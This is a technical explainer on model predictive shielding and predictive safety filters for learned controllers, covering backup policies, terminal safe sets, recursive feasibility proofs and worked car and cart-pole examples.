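# Backup policies and terminal safe sets in model predictive shielding

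## Why a few steps of lookahead do not keep an agent safe

Model predictive shielding is a way to run a learned controller on a machine that must never break certain rules, such as a car that must not hit a wall. A second program, the shield, checks each action the controller proposes by predicting where it would lead. The shield allows the action only if a simpler fallback controller could then bring the machine to a condition in which it can stay safe indefinitely. Otherwise the fallback controller acts instead. The technique belongs to control engineering and to safe reinforcement learning, the study of how machines can learn by trial and reward without doing damage.

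The controller that pursues the goal is the *task policy*. It is usually a neural network, and it has no safety guarantee. The *shield*, often called a *safety filter*, is the runtime component that passes, replaces or corrects each action the task policy proposes. To make predictions, the shield needs a model of the dynamics, a function f that takes the present state x and an action u and returns the next state, x′ = f(x, u). The state holds whatever the prediction requires. For a car on a straight road, it includes the car's speed and its distance from the obstacle. For a pole balanced on a cart, it includes the cart's position and velocity and the pole's angle and angular velocity. We assume for now that the model is exact and that the obstacles do not move.

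The *constraint set* contains every state that breaks no safety rule at that moment, whether or not the machine can still avoid a violation later. A car half a metre from a wall is in the constraint set whether it is parked or driving towards the wall at 100 km/h.

### One second of foresight

Suppose a car can accelerate at 2 m/s² or brake at 5 m/s², and chooses an action every half second. It is heading towards a wall 14.75 m away at 11 m/s, and the task policy proposes to accelerate. The shield allows an action if the car can take it for half a second and then brake fully for another half second without a collision. At speed v the car needs v²/10 metres to stop, which gives the last column below.

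| Moment | Distance to wall | Speed | Distance needed to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 14.75 m | 11 m/s | 12.1 m |
| After 0.5 s of accelerating | 9 m | 12 m/s | 14.4 m |
| After 0.5 s of braking | 3.625 m | 9.5 m/s | 9.025 m |

The car touches nothing during that second, so the shield accepts the action. Half a second later the shield checks again and finds no acceptable action, because even under full braking the car would travel 9.5 m in the next second, and only 9 m remain. The car brakes fully and hits the wall at about 7.3 m/s.

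If the shield instead requires that the car be able to stop before the wall, it blocks the proposed acceleration, because the car would then need 14.4 m to stop and have only 9 m. If the car brakes immediately, it stops 2.65 m before the wall.

A longer lookahead would have caught this particular case, but the same failure would occur at higher speeds. A two-second check lets a car at 30 m/s accelerate when it is 60 m from the wall, and that car needs 90 m to stop even if it brakes immediately. If the car has a known top speed, a long enough horizon prevents this, but only because the second half of the predicted plan then includes the stop. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (Derajić, 2026) makes the same point about robot planners in general. A plan can satisfy every constraint within its horizon and still end at high speed close to an obstacle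 just beyond it, and lengthening the horizon postpones the problem while requiring more and more computation. Roboticists call the states in which the car has not crashed but can no longer avoid crashing *inevitable collision states*.

### Short lookahead in practice

Video games are a clean test of lookahead because the emulator is a perfect model. In *Shielding Atari Games with Bounded Prescience*, Giacobbe and Kroening (2021) built a shield that searched the emulator before each move for a continuation that stayed safe for a fixed number of steps, with no condition on where it ended. With five steps, both of the agents they shielded satisfied all the rules classed as shallow, such as not letting a gun overheat. A rule was shallow if a safe way out still existed at most ten frames before any violation. In Bowling, by contrast, the ball misses the pins hundreds of frames after the throw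 that caused the miss.

Looking hundreds of frames ahead was infeasible because, with n actions, the search may have to try n^H sequences of length H. Atari games have up to 18 actions, which makes about 1.9 million sequences for five steps and 3.6 trillion for ten. The search usually finds a safe continuation long before trying them all, but the measured computation still grew exponentially with H. When no safe continuation existed, the shield returned control to the original agent.

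*Do Androids Dream of Electric Fences?* (2021) later made a longer horizon of 15 steps practical by replacing the emulator with a learned, compressed model of the environment. The paper also states that, with bounded lookahead, an agent that starts in a safe state can still end in an unsafe one if the violation comes more steps after its cause than the shield checks. *Approximate Model-Based Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) illustrates this with a robot that looks two squares ahead. The robot avoids the nearest vat of acid but steps onto a conveyor belt that leads to a disaster it can no longer escape.

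A filter without a terminal condition can still work well if the vehicle can stop almost immediately. Jun and Joa (2026), in *Predictive Safety Filter for Multi-Modal Learned Policies*, filtered learned parking policies with horizons of one and two seconds and no requirement on the last planned state. In 100 simulated scenarios, the filtered car never collided at either horizon, and it reached a parking goal 98 and 99 times, respectively. In their model, the car reaches any commanded speed within one 0.1 s step. At the top speed of 3 m/s, it rolls at most 0.3 m after an order to stop, so a collision-free plan already leaves room to stop. The result does not carry over to a car that must slow down gradually.

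### The sets behind the check

The full-stop check was right to end its prediction with the car at rest short of the wall, because the car will stay there. Such a state belongs to an *invariant set*, which the system never leaves once inside, under a given controller. A set is *control invariant* if some admissible controller can keep the system in it. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026) states this as a one-step condition that, from every state in the set, some permitted input keeps the next state in the set. A working hover controller can likewise hold a drone in place indefinitely if the model ignores the battery. To account for a real battery, the model would have to include its charge in the state.

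A shield needs an invariant set that the designer knows and that lies inside the constraint set. Every backup plan must end in this *terminal safe set*. For the car, it can be all the states at rest short of the wall, and for the drone, all the hovering positions in free air. A motionless, perfectly upright pole stays upright in theory, but the smallest nudge topples it. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding* (Bastani, 2019) therefore uses a region around the upright position from which a feedback controller provably keeps the pole within its permitted angle.

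The *backup policy* is a fallback controller meant to bring the system into the terminal safe set and keep it there. The car's backup policy brakes, the drone's cancels its velocity and hovers, and the one for the pole moves the cart to catch it. From some states, the backup policy starts too late to work. The *recoverable set* contains the states from which the backup policy reaches the terminal safe set within the *horizon* without breaking a constraint on the way. The horizon is the number of steps, or the length of time, over which the shield predicts.

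Even a state outside the recoverable set may be salvageable by some cleverer manoeuvre. The *largest control invariant set*, also known as the viability kernel, contains all states from which some admissible control keeps the system safe forever. Derajić derives it for a vehicle on a line in front of a wall: if the vehicle is moving towards the wall at speed v and can brake at b, it must be at least v²/(2b) away. For the car above that is v²/10, exactly the last column of the table. No sound shield can allow more than this set, because every state outside it leads to a violation whatever anyone does. The sets nest:

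terminal safe set ⊆ recoverable set ⊆ largest control invariant set ⊆ constraint set

The one-second check missed the gap on the right. The gap in the middle is what the task policy loses in exchange for protection. Engineers call this loss *conservatism*, the refusal or alteration of actions that would have been safe. On a straight road, a backup policy of full braking with a long enough horizon leaves no such gap, because nothing stops the car sooner. With a one-second horizon, however, the same car could never exceed 5 m/s, even with a kilometre of empty road ahead, because braking can slow it by only 5 m/s in that time. If the car can steer, a backup policy that only brakes also rules out approaches from which the car could have swerved safely.

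Bastani's 2019 cart-pole experiment shows how much the recoverable set matters. The task policy had to move the cart to the right while keeping the pole within 0.15 radians of upright. When the shield confined the system to the terminal safe set, with no recovery from outside it, there were no violations, but the cart barely moved. Adding a trained recovery policy with a horizon of 100 steps let the cart travel much further, still without a violation. The unshielded policy moved the cart further still and was also safe on runs of the length it had trained for. On runs five times as long, its safety fell to nearly zero, while both shielded versions still had no violations.

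The full-stop check on the car has *recursive feasibility*, which means that if a valid backup plan exists now, one will also exist at the next step. The rest of an unfinished braking manoeuvre is itself a valid plan, so it follows by induction that the guarantee has no time limit. The one-second check lacks this property because the car had a valid plan at the first decision but none at the second.

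There are two common ways to look for the plan. *Model predictive shielding* (MPS) simulates one fixed backup policy from the state the proposed action would lead to. A *predictive safety filter* (PSF) uses optimisation to search for a backup plan whose first input is as close as possible to the proposed action. If the car is not allowed to accelerate, MPS makes it brake at the full 5 m/s². A PSF would make it brake at about 2.45 m/s² for the next half second, which still leaves just enough road if the car brakes fully afterwards.

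### Where the idea came from

The terminal safe set predates this work on learned policies. In model predictive control, a controller repeatedly optimises a short plan, carries out its first action and plans again from the new state. It faces the same difficulty at the end of each plan. By the late 1990s, control theorists had addressed this by requiring the last planned state to lie in a set where a known local controller can take over.

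Shielding came from the formal verification of software and hardware. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017), Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues computed a shield before learning began, by solving a game in which the environment is an opponent that wins if the system enters an unsafe state. They required the shield to interfere only when necessary for safety. Their example was a car heading for a cliff, which must slow down long before the edge, while nothing yet looks abnormal.

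In 2018, *Linear model predictive safety certification for learning-based control* (Wabersich and Zeilinger, 2018) combined the two lines of work by placing a predictive controller behind an arbitrary learned policy for linear systems. Later that year, *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems* (Wabersich and Zeilinger, 2018) extended the scheme to nonlinear systems under the name predictive safety filter. In its simulation, a policy learned to swing a pendulum upright within eight episodes, about 30 seconds of experience, without exceeding the angle limits. In 2019, Bastani introduced MPS, which replaced the optimisation with a simulation, so the recovery policy could be anything, including another neural network.

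*Robust Model Predictive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Dynamics* (2019) extended model predictive shielding to systems with random disturbances, and *Dynamic Model Predictive Shielding for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) took the task's reward into account when choosing recovery plans. The recovery-based shielding of 2026 uses a dynamics model learned from data, but it still switches between a learned policy and a backup controller that leads to a verified invariant set. These methods all need someone to supply a description of the safe states before the shield can plan a way back to them, a dependence identified in *Approximating Safety Feedback Without a Safety Oracle via Model Predictive Control* (2025).

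### Checking one state instead of all of them

The older way to guarantee safety is to prove, before the machine runs, that from every possible starting state the system stays in the constraint set at every future time. This requires computing over the whole state space, which grows exponentially with the number of variables. At 100 grid points per variable, the car's distance and speed require 10,000 points. A drone model with twelve variables, for position, orientation and their rates of change, would require 10²⁴. Derajić puts the practical limit of grid-based computation at roughly five or six variables.

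Obstacles add to the computation because a solution for one arrangement of walls does not hold for another. The engineer has to repeat the computation for each new arrangement or, as Bastani notes, encode the surroundings in the state, which adds still more variables.

A shield that checks online has much less to check, because only the state that follows the task policy's proposed action needs to be recoverable. MPS simulates one step for that action and at most N steps for the backup policy, so the computation grows in proportion to the horizon. Unlike the Atari search, this simulation does not branch, because the backup policy determines every later action. If the computer runs out of time, the shield can treat the state as unrecoverable and use the backup policy, which sacrifices some performance but no safety.

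The terminal safe set still requires a proof in advance. But *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on the field, points out that this set can be small and simple, and that online planning enlarges the region in which the filter can certify safety. Because a PSF searches more widely, it has to solve a harder problem at every step. This problem is a quadratic program for linear dynamics and constraints, which solvers handle reliably, but for nonlinear dynamics it is generally a nonconvex program, which they may solve only to a local optimum.

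Where the exhaustive computation is feasible, it closely approximates the largest control invariant set, which gives a task policy almost all the freedom it can safely have. Looking up the result at runtime takes little computation. Derajić showed in 2026 that neural networks can approximate such solutions for systems with as many as 13 state variables. However, a small error near the boundary can label an unsafe state as safe, so the network alone does not provide the proof of safety that the grid was meant to provide.

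## How a fallback plan makes the guarantee last

A shield that predicts online can keep a machine safe indefinitely because having a valid backup plan at one step guarantees that there will be one at the next. The argument is simplest for model predictive shielding (MPS), where the backup policy provides the plan.

### The MPS check, step by step

Let x be the current state, b(x) the action the backup policy takes in that state, and N the horizon. Bastani's 2019 algorithm does the following at every control step.

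1. Take the task policy's proposed action u and compute the state it would lead to, x′ = f(x, u).
2. If x′ lies in the terminal safe set, accept u. If x′ breaks a constraint, refuse u.
3. If neither holds, simulate one step of the backup policy, so that f(x′, b(x′)) becomes the new x′, and repeat the test in step 2. If N simulated steps have not reached the terminal safe set, refuse u.
4. After an acceptance, apply u. After a refusal, apply b(x). Then measure the new state and start again.

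The car from the previous section illustrates the algorithm. Its task policy calls for acceleration, and its backup policy brakes fully. The horizon is five steps of half a second each.

| Time | If the car accelerates first, then brakes | If the car brakes at once |
|---|---|---|
| Now | 14.75 m, 11 m/s | 14.75 m, 11 m/s |
| 0.5 s | 9 m, 12 m/s | 9.875 m, 8.5 m/s |
| 1.0 s | 3.625 m, 9.5 m/s | 6.25 m, 6 m/s |
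| 1.5 s | collision | 3.875 m, 3.5 m/s |
| 2.0 s | | 2.75 m, 1 m/s |
| 2.5 s | | 2.65 m, at rest |

The shield simulates only the middle column. It finds the collision in the second simulated braking step, so it brakes instead of accelerating. It does not simulate the right-hand column because the check that let the car into its present state already showed that braking from there works.

The shield can return control to the task policy after one step of braking, before the car has fully stopped. After that half-second step, the car has 9.875 m left at 8.5 m/s. Suppose the task policy then proposes milder braking, at 2 m/s². That would leave 5.875 m at 7.5 m/s, and the car needs 5.625 m to stop from that speed, so the shield accepts the proposal.

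The table samples the motion every half second, and a car at 12 m/s covers 6 m in that time. A check of only the sampled states could miss a pedestrian standing between two of them. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (Kim, Menon and colleagues, 2026), a review of the method, therefore requires the whole continuous path to stay in the constraint set, including the stretch under the task policy's action.

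### The proof by induction

The claim is that if the current state is recoverable, the state after the shield's decision is recoverable too. Every recoverable state satisfies the constraints. So, by induction, a machine that starts in a recoverable state never violates the constraints.

If the shield accepts the action, the machine moves to exactly the state x′ from which the shield has just simulated a successful backup run, so x′ is recoverable.

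Suppose instead that the shield rejects the proposed action. Bastani's proof gives no argument for this case beyond the word "clearly". *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, 2026) gives the full argument, which is roughly as follows. The current state x is recoverable, so the backup policy, started from x, produces a run of states x, z₁, z₂ and so on that breaks no constraint and enters the terminal safe set within N steps. Applying the backup action b(x) moves the machine to z₁. From there the backup policy produces z₂, z₃ and the rest, which is the same run without its first state. This shorter run also breaks no constraint and reaches the terminal safe set, so z₁ is recoverable.

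The argument so far doesn't cover the case where x is already in the terminal safe set, because there may be no run left to shorten. The proof handles this case using invariance. The backup policy keeps the machine in the set, so z₁ is also in the set and therefore recoverable. Without invariance, the machine can enter the terminal safe set, take one more step, and have no plan. Mootz and colleagues need invariance at a slightly different place, because they define a recoverable state as one whose run is in the terminal set after exactly the full horizon. Dropping the first state leaves that run one step short, and invariance guarantees that the state added at the end is also in the set.

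The proof assumes nothing about the task policy, which could be half-trained or have its actions chosen by an adversary. Engineers can therefore retrain it without redoing the safety argument. The proof also requires little of the backup policy, which does not have to rescue the machine from every state in the constraint set. As Kim and colleagues stress, each check covers only one trajectory. A clumsy backup policy leads to more refusals and leaves the task policy less freedom, but the guarantee still holds.

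### Searching for a plan instead of simulating one

A predictive safety filter plans its fallback manoeuvre as it runs. At each step it solves an optimisation problem over a sequence of inputs u(0), …, u(N−1) and the states x(0), …, x(N) they produce. Let X be the constraint set, U the set of inputs the machine can physically deliver, and S the terminal safe set.

| Part of the problem | Formula |
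|---|---|
| Objective | minimise the distance ‖u(0) − u‖ to the proposed action u |
| Starting point | x(0) = current state |
| Dynamics | x(i+1) = f(x(i), u(i)) for i = 0, …, N−1 |
| Constraints | x(i) ∈ X and u(i) ∈ U for i = 0, …, N−1 |
| Terminal condition | x(N) ∈ S |

The filter applies u(0) and solves the problem again at the next step. If a valid plan begins with the proposed action, the objective can reach zero and the filter applies that action unchanged. Otherwise, it applies the input closest to the proposed action that does begin a valid plan. Wabersich and Zeilinger described this version, for a perfectly known model, in 2018, and the 2026 tutorial by Schoellig and colleagues uses essentially the same problem.

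It is not obvious that the problem will have a solution next time. The standard proof builds one by shifting the old plan. Suppose the filter has a valid plan now and applies its first input. Because the model is exact, the machine arrives at x(1), just as planned. Now do two things:

- Drop u(0), which the machine has already used. The inputs u(1), …, u(N−1) still lead from x(1) to x(N) without breaking a constraint.
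- Append one input from the terminal controller, the known controller that keeps the system in S. Since x(N) is in S and S is invariant under that controller, the extra step ends in S too.

The result is again N inputs long, satisfies every constraint and ends in the terminal safe set, so the new problem has at least one solution. As before, the same argument applies at every later step, and this property is called recursive feasibility.

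In the car's case, the filter's plan was to brake moderately for one half-second step and then fully for four more. After the first step, the four steps of full braking remain, and adding a fifth, in which the car stands still with the brake on, completes a new plan. The filter doesn't have to follow this plan, because the optimiser looks for the valid plan that starts closest to the task policy's new proposal. The proposal appears only in the objective, not in the constraints, so no proposal can make the problem unsolvable.

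### What the search buys

A PSF with a horizon of N+1 steps can accept any action that MPS accepts with N backup steps, if both use the same terminal safe set. The PSF can plan to take the proposed action, apply the backup policy's inputs, and then use the terminal controller for any remaining steps. It can also accept some actions that MPS rejects. For example, it can plan a swerve, or a mix of swerving and braking, where the backup policy can only brake. The PSF therefore certifies at least as many states as MPS, and often more, provided the solver finds the plans that exist.

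Giving the task policy this freedom takes more computation than MPS needs. In simulations by Kim and colleagues, MPS took 1.31 ms on average for a robot in a hallway with a 12-second backup horizon, and 2.64 ms for a car model with eight state variables and a 3-second backup horizon. The shield had to decide every 100 ms in the hallway and every 50 ms on the road, so it used about 1 and 5 per cent of the available time, respectively.

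*Shield-Loco* (2026) illustrates how long a search can take on real hardware. Its predictive filter chose footholds among obstacles for the Unitree Go2, a four-legged robot. Each optimisation took about 200 ms with a horizon of six steps and about 400 ms with eight, but the longer horizon let the filter intervene less aggressively. The machine was different from Kim and colleagues' and the planning problem much harder, so the gap between the two sets of timings overstates the effect of the method alone. Still, a designer might settle for a fixed backup policy to avoid such delays.

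### What the proofs assume

Both proofs assume that the system starts in a recoverable state, the model is exact and deterministic, the constraints do not change, the backup behaves as simulated, and the computation finishes in time. Each assumption is needed for a particular step of the argument.

The induction requires a valid plan at the first step. If the shield is switched on when the car is 9 m from the wall at 12 m/s, MPS will correctly block acceleration and apply full braking, but the car will still crash. A PSF has no feasible plan in that state and returns no input. The usual remedy is to start inside the terminal safe set, as Bastani assumes, because running the terminal controller is a valid first plan there. For a car, this means starting parked. *Uncertainty-Aware Predictive Safety Filters for Probabilistic Neural Network Dynamics* (2026) does the same for a filter with a learned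 model.

Both proofs treat the predicted next state as the real one, which requires an exact, deterministic model. Suppose the shield's model has the car braking at 5 m/s², but the road is wet and the brakes deliver only 4. At 10 m/s and 10 m from the wall, the simulation shows the car stopping just in time. The real car needs 12.5 m and hits the wall at about 4.5 m/s. Wabersich and Zeilinger (2021) warned in *Predictive control barrier functions* that, with a PSF, the machine may land in a state from which no valid plan exists. The filter then has no safe input to offer. Designers guard against bounded errors by planning with tightened constraints.

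A model that is accurate enough to perform a task can still be too crude to guarantee safety. In *Safety-Aware Dimension Selection for Reduced-Order Model Predictive Control*, Asadi and Sharma (2026) simulated a system with 160 state variables and a predictive controller that compressed them into fewer coordinates to save computing time. One coordinate was enough for good performance, but with that model and no allowance for its errors, the system repeatedly crossed the safety boundary. Another version of the controller bounded the prediction error and added coordinates until it could verify a plan. It used up to 32 coordinates near the boundary, and the system stayed safe.

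The shield's safety check can also be wrong. Mootz and colleagues study filters that judge safety from camera images with a trained classifier, calibrated so that it passes an unsafe action with probability at most δ. Refusing an action is still harmless, by the argument above, so under the conditions of their theorem the machine leaves the recoverable set in any one step with probability at most δ. Over many steps, however, these bounds add up. With δ at 1% and 20 decisions a second, the total reaches 100% after five seconds and no longer guarantees anything. The real risk may be far lower, since a good task policy seldom proposes unsafe actions, but the guarantee now holds only for a limited time.

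An old plan may no longer be valid when the constraints change. The shortened backup run and the shifted PSF plan are valid because their states were checked earlier, against the constraints at that time. Suppose the car is moving at 8.5 m/s with 9.875 m of free road, which is enough to stop, and a gate drops 6 m ahead. The car brakes at once but still hits the gate at 3.5 m/s. The terminal safe set can also become invalid because, as Derajić notes, it depends on the obstacles. In the hallway that Kim and colleagues simulated, an obstacle as wide as the corridor sweeps through it faster than the robot can drive. The robot would be hit if it stopped in the corridor, so the terminal safe set consists of a side pocket and the goal area.

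The backup also has to do in reality what it did in the simulation. Mootz and colleagues make part of this explicit by requiring a *stationary* backup policy, one whose action depends only on the current state. A policy that brakes for one second and then turns into a lay-by is not stationary if the state doesn't include the time spent braking. If the shield restarts this policy at each refusal, the second of braking also restarts, and the car may drive past the lay-by without turning. The refused case of the proof depends only on the run from z₁ being the old run without its first state, and this is no longer true. Adding the timer to the state repairs the proof. A backup policy that picks its actions at random causes a similar problem, because one successful simulation is little evidence that the next draw will succeed.

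### When the answer comes late

The remaining assumption, that the shield gets an answer in time, is the easiest to relax in MPS. The shield can safely treat a timeout as a refusal because the proof's refusal case doesn't depend on why the action was refused. It requires only that the current state be recoverable, which the previous step established, so the shield would be just as safe if it also refused actions at random.

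Only the backup action must always be ready on time, so it has to be quick to compute. A parked car would never move if every check ran out of time.

A late answer is more dangerous if the machine keeps moving while it waits. In the *Shield-Loco* trials, a separate walking policy followed the latest foot targets 50 times a second while the optimiser was still computing, and the robot remained stable. The safety guarantee doesn't cover this motion, though, because by the time a 400 ms computation finishes, the robot has left the state the plan started from. The proof would apply only if the filter had planned from the state the robot would be in when the answer arrived.

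A PSF cannot simply reject an action, because it has no fixed backup policy to use instead. It also has more ways to fail. For nonlinear dynamics, the solver usually searches locally and may get stuck, returning nothing even though a valid plan exists. Asadi and Sharma point out that such a solver cannot prove that there is no plan. The shift argument guarantees that a solution exists, but not that the solver will find it.

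Asadi and Sharma's controller stores the unused inputs of its last verified plan. Whenever it fails to verify a new plan, it applies the next stored input, and when none are left, it hands over to the terminal controller. It has already checked the states along the stored plan, and the last of them lies in the terminal safe set, so the system would stay safe even if the solver failed at every step from then on. Task performance suffers, however, because the task policy has no influence while the stored plan runs.

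The solver also does not have to find the best plan, because any plan that satisfies the constraints supports the proof. Stopping the optimiser early therefore sacrifices only closeness to the proposed action. Before accepting a plan, Asadi and Sharma's controller recomputes the predicted states and their error bounds and checks the constraints again.

Stored plans are nearly as old as the filter. Wabersich and Zeilinger's linear scheme of 2018 picked the next stored input by counting the steps since the last successful optimisation. After a failure, their nonlinear filter of the same year instead solved the problem again with the horizon one step shorter, then two steps shorter, and so on. The rest of the old plan always fits the shorter horizon, so a solution exists, and the filter can still adjust the plan towards the task policy's proposed input. But this relies on the solver succeeding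 at the second attempt, whereas replaying stored inputs requires no solver.

The mechanism also makes it possible to use terminal sets that are safe without being invariant, a weaker requirement than the one used so far. In the paper's pendulum experiment, the terminal set contained all states in which the pendulum was within 30 degrees of hanging straight down and moving at no more than 30 degrees per second, with the motor off. A pendulum at the edge of that set and still swinging outwards leaves it immediately, though gravity should bring it back well before the limit at 60 degrees on that side. The step appended in the shift argument may then end outside the set, and the full-length problem can become unsolvable even for a perfect solver. Following the old plan to its end and then leaving the motor off still keeps the pendulum within its limits.

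Replaying a plan without feedback works only if the model is exact, as Asadi and Sharma state when they introduce their stored inputs. On a real machine, small errors push the state away from the planned path, and a fixed list of inputs does not correct them. The linear scheme of 2018 therefore added a correction to each stored input, proportional to the gap between the real state and the planned one.

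## Computing the terminal safe set

Both proofs assume that the designer has found a terminal safe set and a terminal controller that keeps the machine inside it without violating the state or input limits. Model predictive control usually adds a condition that the controller's cost falls at every step, which makes the machine converge to a target, as in *Bilinear Koopman-Based Robust Model Predictive Control for Unknown Nonlinear Systems* (2026). A shield doesn't need this condition, because a machine that stays in the set is safe even if it never converges.

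Wabersich and Zeilinger suggested looking for a terminal safe set in existing designs from model predictive control, in regions around stable resting states, and in an engineer's knowledge of the machine. The search deserves more effort when a larger set would give the task policy much more freedom.

### How large the set has to be

Take a system with a single state variable, x⁺ = 1.2x + u, where x⁺ is the next state and u is the motor input, limited to |u| ≤ 0.5. Without control, |x| grows by 20% per step. Let the constraint set be |x| ≤ 3.

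The control law u = −0.7x turns the system into x⁺ = 0.5x, which halves x at every step. The motor can apply this input only while 0.7|x| ≤ 0.5, so |x| ≤ 0.714 is a valid terminal safe set.

When x is positive, the most any controller can do is push back at full strength, which makes the next state 1.2x − 0.5. This is smaller than x only if x is below 2.5. At 2.5, a full push holds the system in place but cannot bring it closer to zero. At 2.6, the next state is 2.62, and the system keeps moving away from zero whatever the controller does. So the largest control invariant set ends at ±2.5, and every state strictly between −2.5 and 2.5 is recoverable, given enough time.

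Now let the backup policy push at full strength until the system enters the terminal safe set. Each step multiplies the distance to 2.5 by 1.2. If the terminal safe set is |x| ≤ s, then N steps recover every state with

|x| ≤ 2.5 − (2.5 − s)/1.2^N.

The table compares three terminal safe sets. For the single point x = 0, the last push has to be weaker so that the system lands exactly on zero.

| Terminal safe set | No backup steps | 5 steps | 10 steps |
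|---|---|---|---|
| x = 0 only | 0 | 1.50 | 2.10 |
| \|x\| ≤ 0.714, from u = −0.7x | 0.714 | 1.78 | 2.21 |
| \|x\| ≤ 2, from u = −0.25x | 2 | 2.30 | 2.42 |

With no backup steps, the task policy can operate only within the terminal safe set. With ten, a terminal safe set containing a single point lets it operate in 84% of the largest control invariant set, and the interval up to 0.714 raises this to 88%. A small terminal safe set can therefore suffice if the horizon is long enough.

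The last row shows that a gentler control law can have a larger safe set because it requires less motor effort. But it shrinks x by only 5% per step, which leaves little margin for disturbances.

Yun, Li and Azizan (2026) found a similar result for a more realistic vehicle in *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning*, where a simulated vehicle had to stay in its lane. They proved safety only for a small region around steady driving and used simulated backup runs to extend it. With a trained backup policy and a long horizon, the recoverable set covered 98.18% of the largest control invariant set among states with a speed of 5 m/s.

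### Resting states

The easiest terminal safe set to compute consists of equilibria, states in which the machine can stay put. A state x is an equilibrium if some admissible input u gives f(x, u) = x. Besides the hovering drone, Bastani lists a robot standing upright and a swimming robot treading water. The designer only has to check that each state satisfies the constraints and that the motors can supply the input needed to stay there.

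This choice suits machines that come to a complete stop, such as a car with its brakes on. It works badly if the backup policy approaches rest gradually. Under u = −0.7x, the example system halves its distance to zero at every step but never reaches it, so a shield that requires x to be exactly zero would reject every proposed action. The designer then needs a region around the resting state, as with the upright pole.

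A vehicle can be moving at an equilibrium of the model. For example, the lane-keeping model of Yun and colleagues leaves out the distance travelled along the road, so driving straight down the middle of the lane at 5 m/s is an equilibrium. A backup plan can then end with the vehicle still moving, which is much less disruptive than an emergency stop. Continuing to drive this way is safe forever only if the lane is endless and empty, as it is in the model.

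### Level sets around a regulator

The usual way to find a region around a resting state starts with a *linear quadratic regulator*. If x is the deviation from rest, this is the linear control law u = Kx that minimises a sum of squared penalties on deviation and effort in a linear model. The calculation also gives a function V(x) = xᵀPx, which is the total penalty predicted by the linear model from x onwards. The candidate region is the *level set* of all states with V(x) ≤ ε, which is an ellipse, or an ellipsoid in higher dimensions.

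The level set is a valid terminal safe set if it meets three conditions:

| Condition | Requirement | Limit on ε |
|---|---|---|
| State limits | aᵀx ≤ b for every x in the set | ε ≤ b²/(aᵀP⁻¹a) |
| Input limits | \|kᵀx\| ≤ u_max for every x in the set | ε ≤ u_max²/(kᵀP⁻¹k) |
| Decrease | V(f(x, Kx)) ≤ V(x) for every x in the set | from an optimisation |

In the table, aᵀx ≤ b is one of the linear state constraints, and kᵀ is the row of K that drives one motor. If the motor must run to hold the machine at rest, as in a hovering drone, u_max is the input it has left. The decrease condition makes the set invariant because V cannot rise above ε from a state where it is at most ε.

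The steps for finding the largest valid level are as follows.

1. Choose a safe resting state and approximate the dynamics near it by a linear model.
2. Choose the penalties and compute K and P.
3. Compute the limit on ε from each state constraint and each motor. The smallest of these is an upper bound.
4. Test the decrease condition at that level. If the test fails, try lower levels. Any level below a valid one is also valid, so repeated halving of the interval finds the largest level that passes the test.

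For a linear model the decrease condition holds everywhere. For a nonlinear one, step 4 has to establish an inequality for infinitely many states at once, and *sum-of-squares programming* is the standard tool. It looks for a polynomial λ(x), never negative, such that

V(x) − V(f(x, Kx)) + λ(x)(V(x) − ε) ≥ 0 for all x.

Inside the level set, V(x) − ε is negative or zero, so the λ term cannot make the expression larger. The rest of the expression must therefore be non-negative on its own, which is the decrease condition. Outside the level set, the λ term can offset an increase in V. Checking that a polynomial is never negative is intractable in general, so the program requires the polynomial to be a sum of squares of other polynomials, which is a stronger condition. A solver for semidefinite programs, a class of convex problems, can search for such a sum efficiently. The search may miss a valid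 level, but any level it finds is valid.

Adding a cubic term to the example system gives the nonlinear system x⁺ = 1.2x + x³ + u. We keep u = −0.7x and use V(x) = x². The state limit of 3 allows ε up to 9, and the motor limit allows ε up to 0.51. The closed loop is x⁺ = 0.5x + x³, which does not increase |x| as long as 0.5 + x² ≤ 1, so the decrease condition allows only ε ≤ 0.5. The multiplier λ(x) = 1.5x² + x⁴ proves that the condition holds at ε = 0.5, because it makes the whole expression equal to zero. The terminal safe set is therefore |x| ≤ 0.707.

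Bastani's program includes the state limits and the decrease condition but no input limits, and the cart-pole experiment allowed any acceleration. Omitting input limits would be dangerous on real hardware. In the linear example, the program would classify the entire constraint set, up to |x| = 3, as safe. But at x = 2.6 the control law requires a push of 1.82, the motor delivers only 0.5, and the state leaves the constraint set.

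This method suits machines with smooth dynamics and a moderate number of state variables. If the closed-loop dynamics are polynomials of degree five, the decrease expression has degree ten, and its certificate is a matrix with 126 rows for four state variables and 6,188 rows for twelve. For a simulated quadrotor with ten state variables and a height limit, Yun and colleagues avoided a large certificate by settling for a level set small enough that the linear model dominates. When they added two side walls, they also had to redesign the terminal safe set.

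Their lane-keeping experiment also suggests that certifying a small set and extending it by simulation works better than certifying a large one directly. A method that used sum-of-squares programming to certify its whole safe region never left the lane, but its typical sideways tracking error was 1.75 m. Extending a small set with a hand-designed backup policy cut the error to 0.97 m, and a trained policy cut it to 0.53 m, also without a violation. Some error was unavoidable because the reference path left the lane by design. The methods also differed in how they corrected actions, so the choice of certified set may not explain the whole gap.

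### The cart-pole and the nearest resting state

Bastani's cart-pole can rest at any position along its track. The physics is the same everywhere, so Bastani computed one regulator and one level set at the origin and shifted them to wherever the cart was. The equations contain sines and cosines, which Bastani replaced with a degree-five polynomial. Strictly, the certificate covers the polynomial and not the cart-pole. Bastani acknowledges this and argues that the approximation is accurate enough in practice, but a proof would need a bound on its error.

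The terminal safe set was the union of the level sets for all positions. A cart confined to this union can move along the track as long as its speed and the pole's tilt stay small. In the earlier experiment, the cart barely moved when the recovery horizon was zero, although the target speed was only 0.1 in the model's units.

Theorem V.6 of the paper states that the terminal controller keeps the machine safe when it starts from any state in the union. At each step, this controller uses the regulator for the nearest resting state. The proof assumes that every state in the union lies in the level set of its nearest resting state, but membership in the union does not guarantee this.

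A cart without a pole is enough to show this. Let p be its position, v its velocity and u its acceleration. With suitable penalties, the linear quadratic regulator for resting position e is u = −(p − e) − 2v, and its level sets have the form

(p − e)² + (p − e)v + v² ≤ ε.

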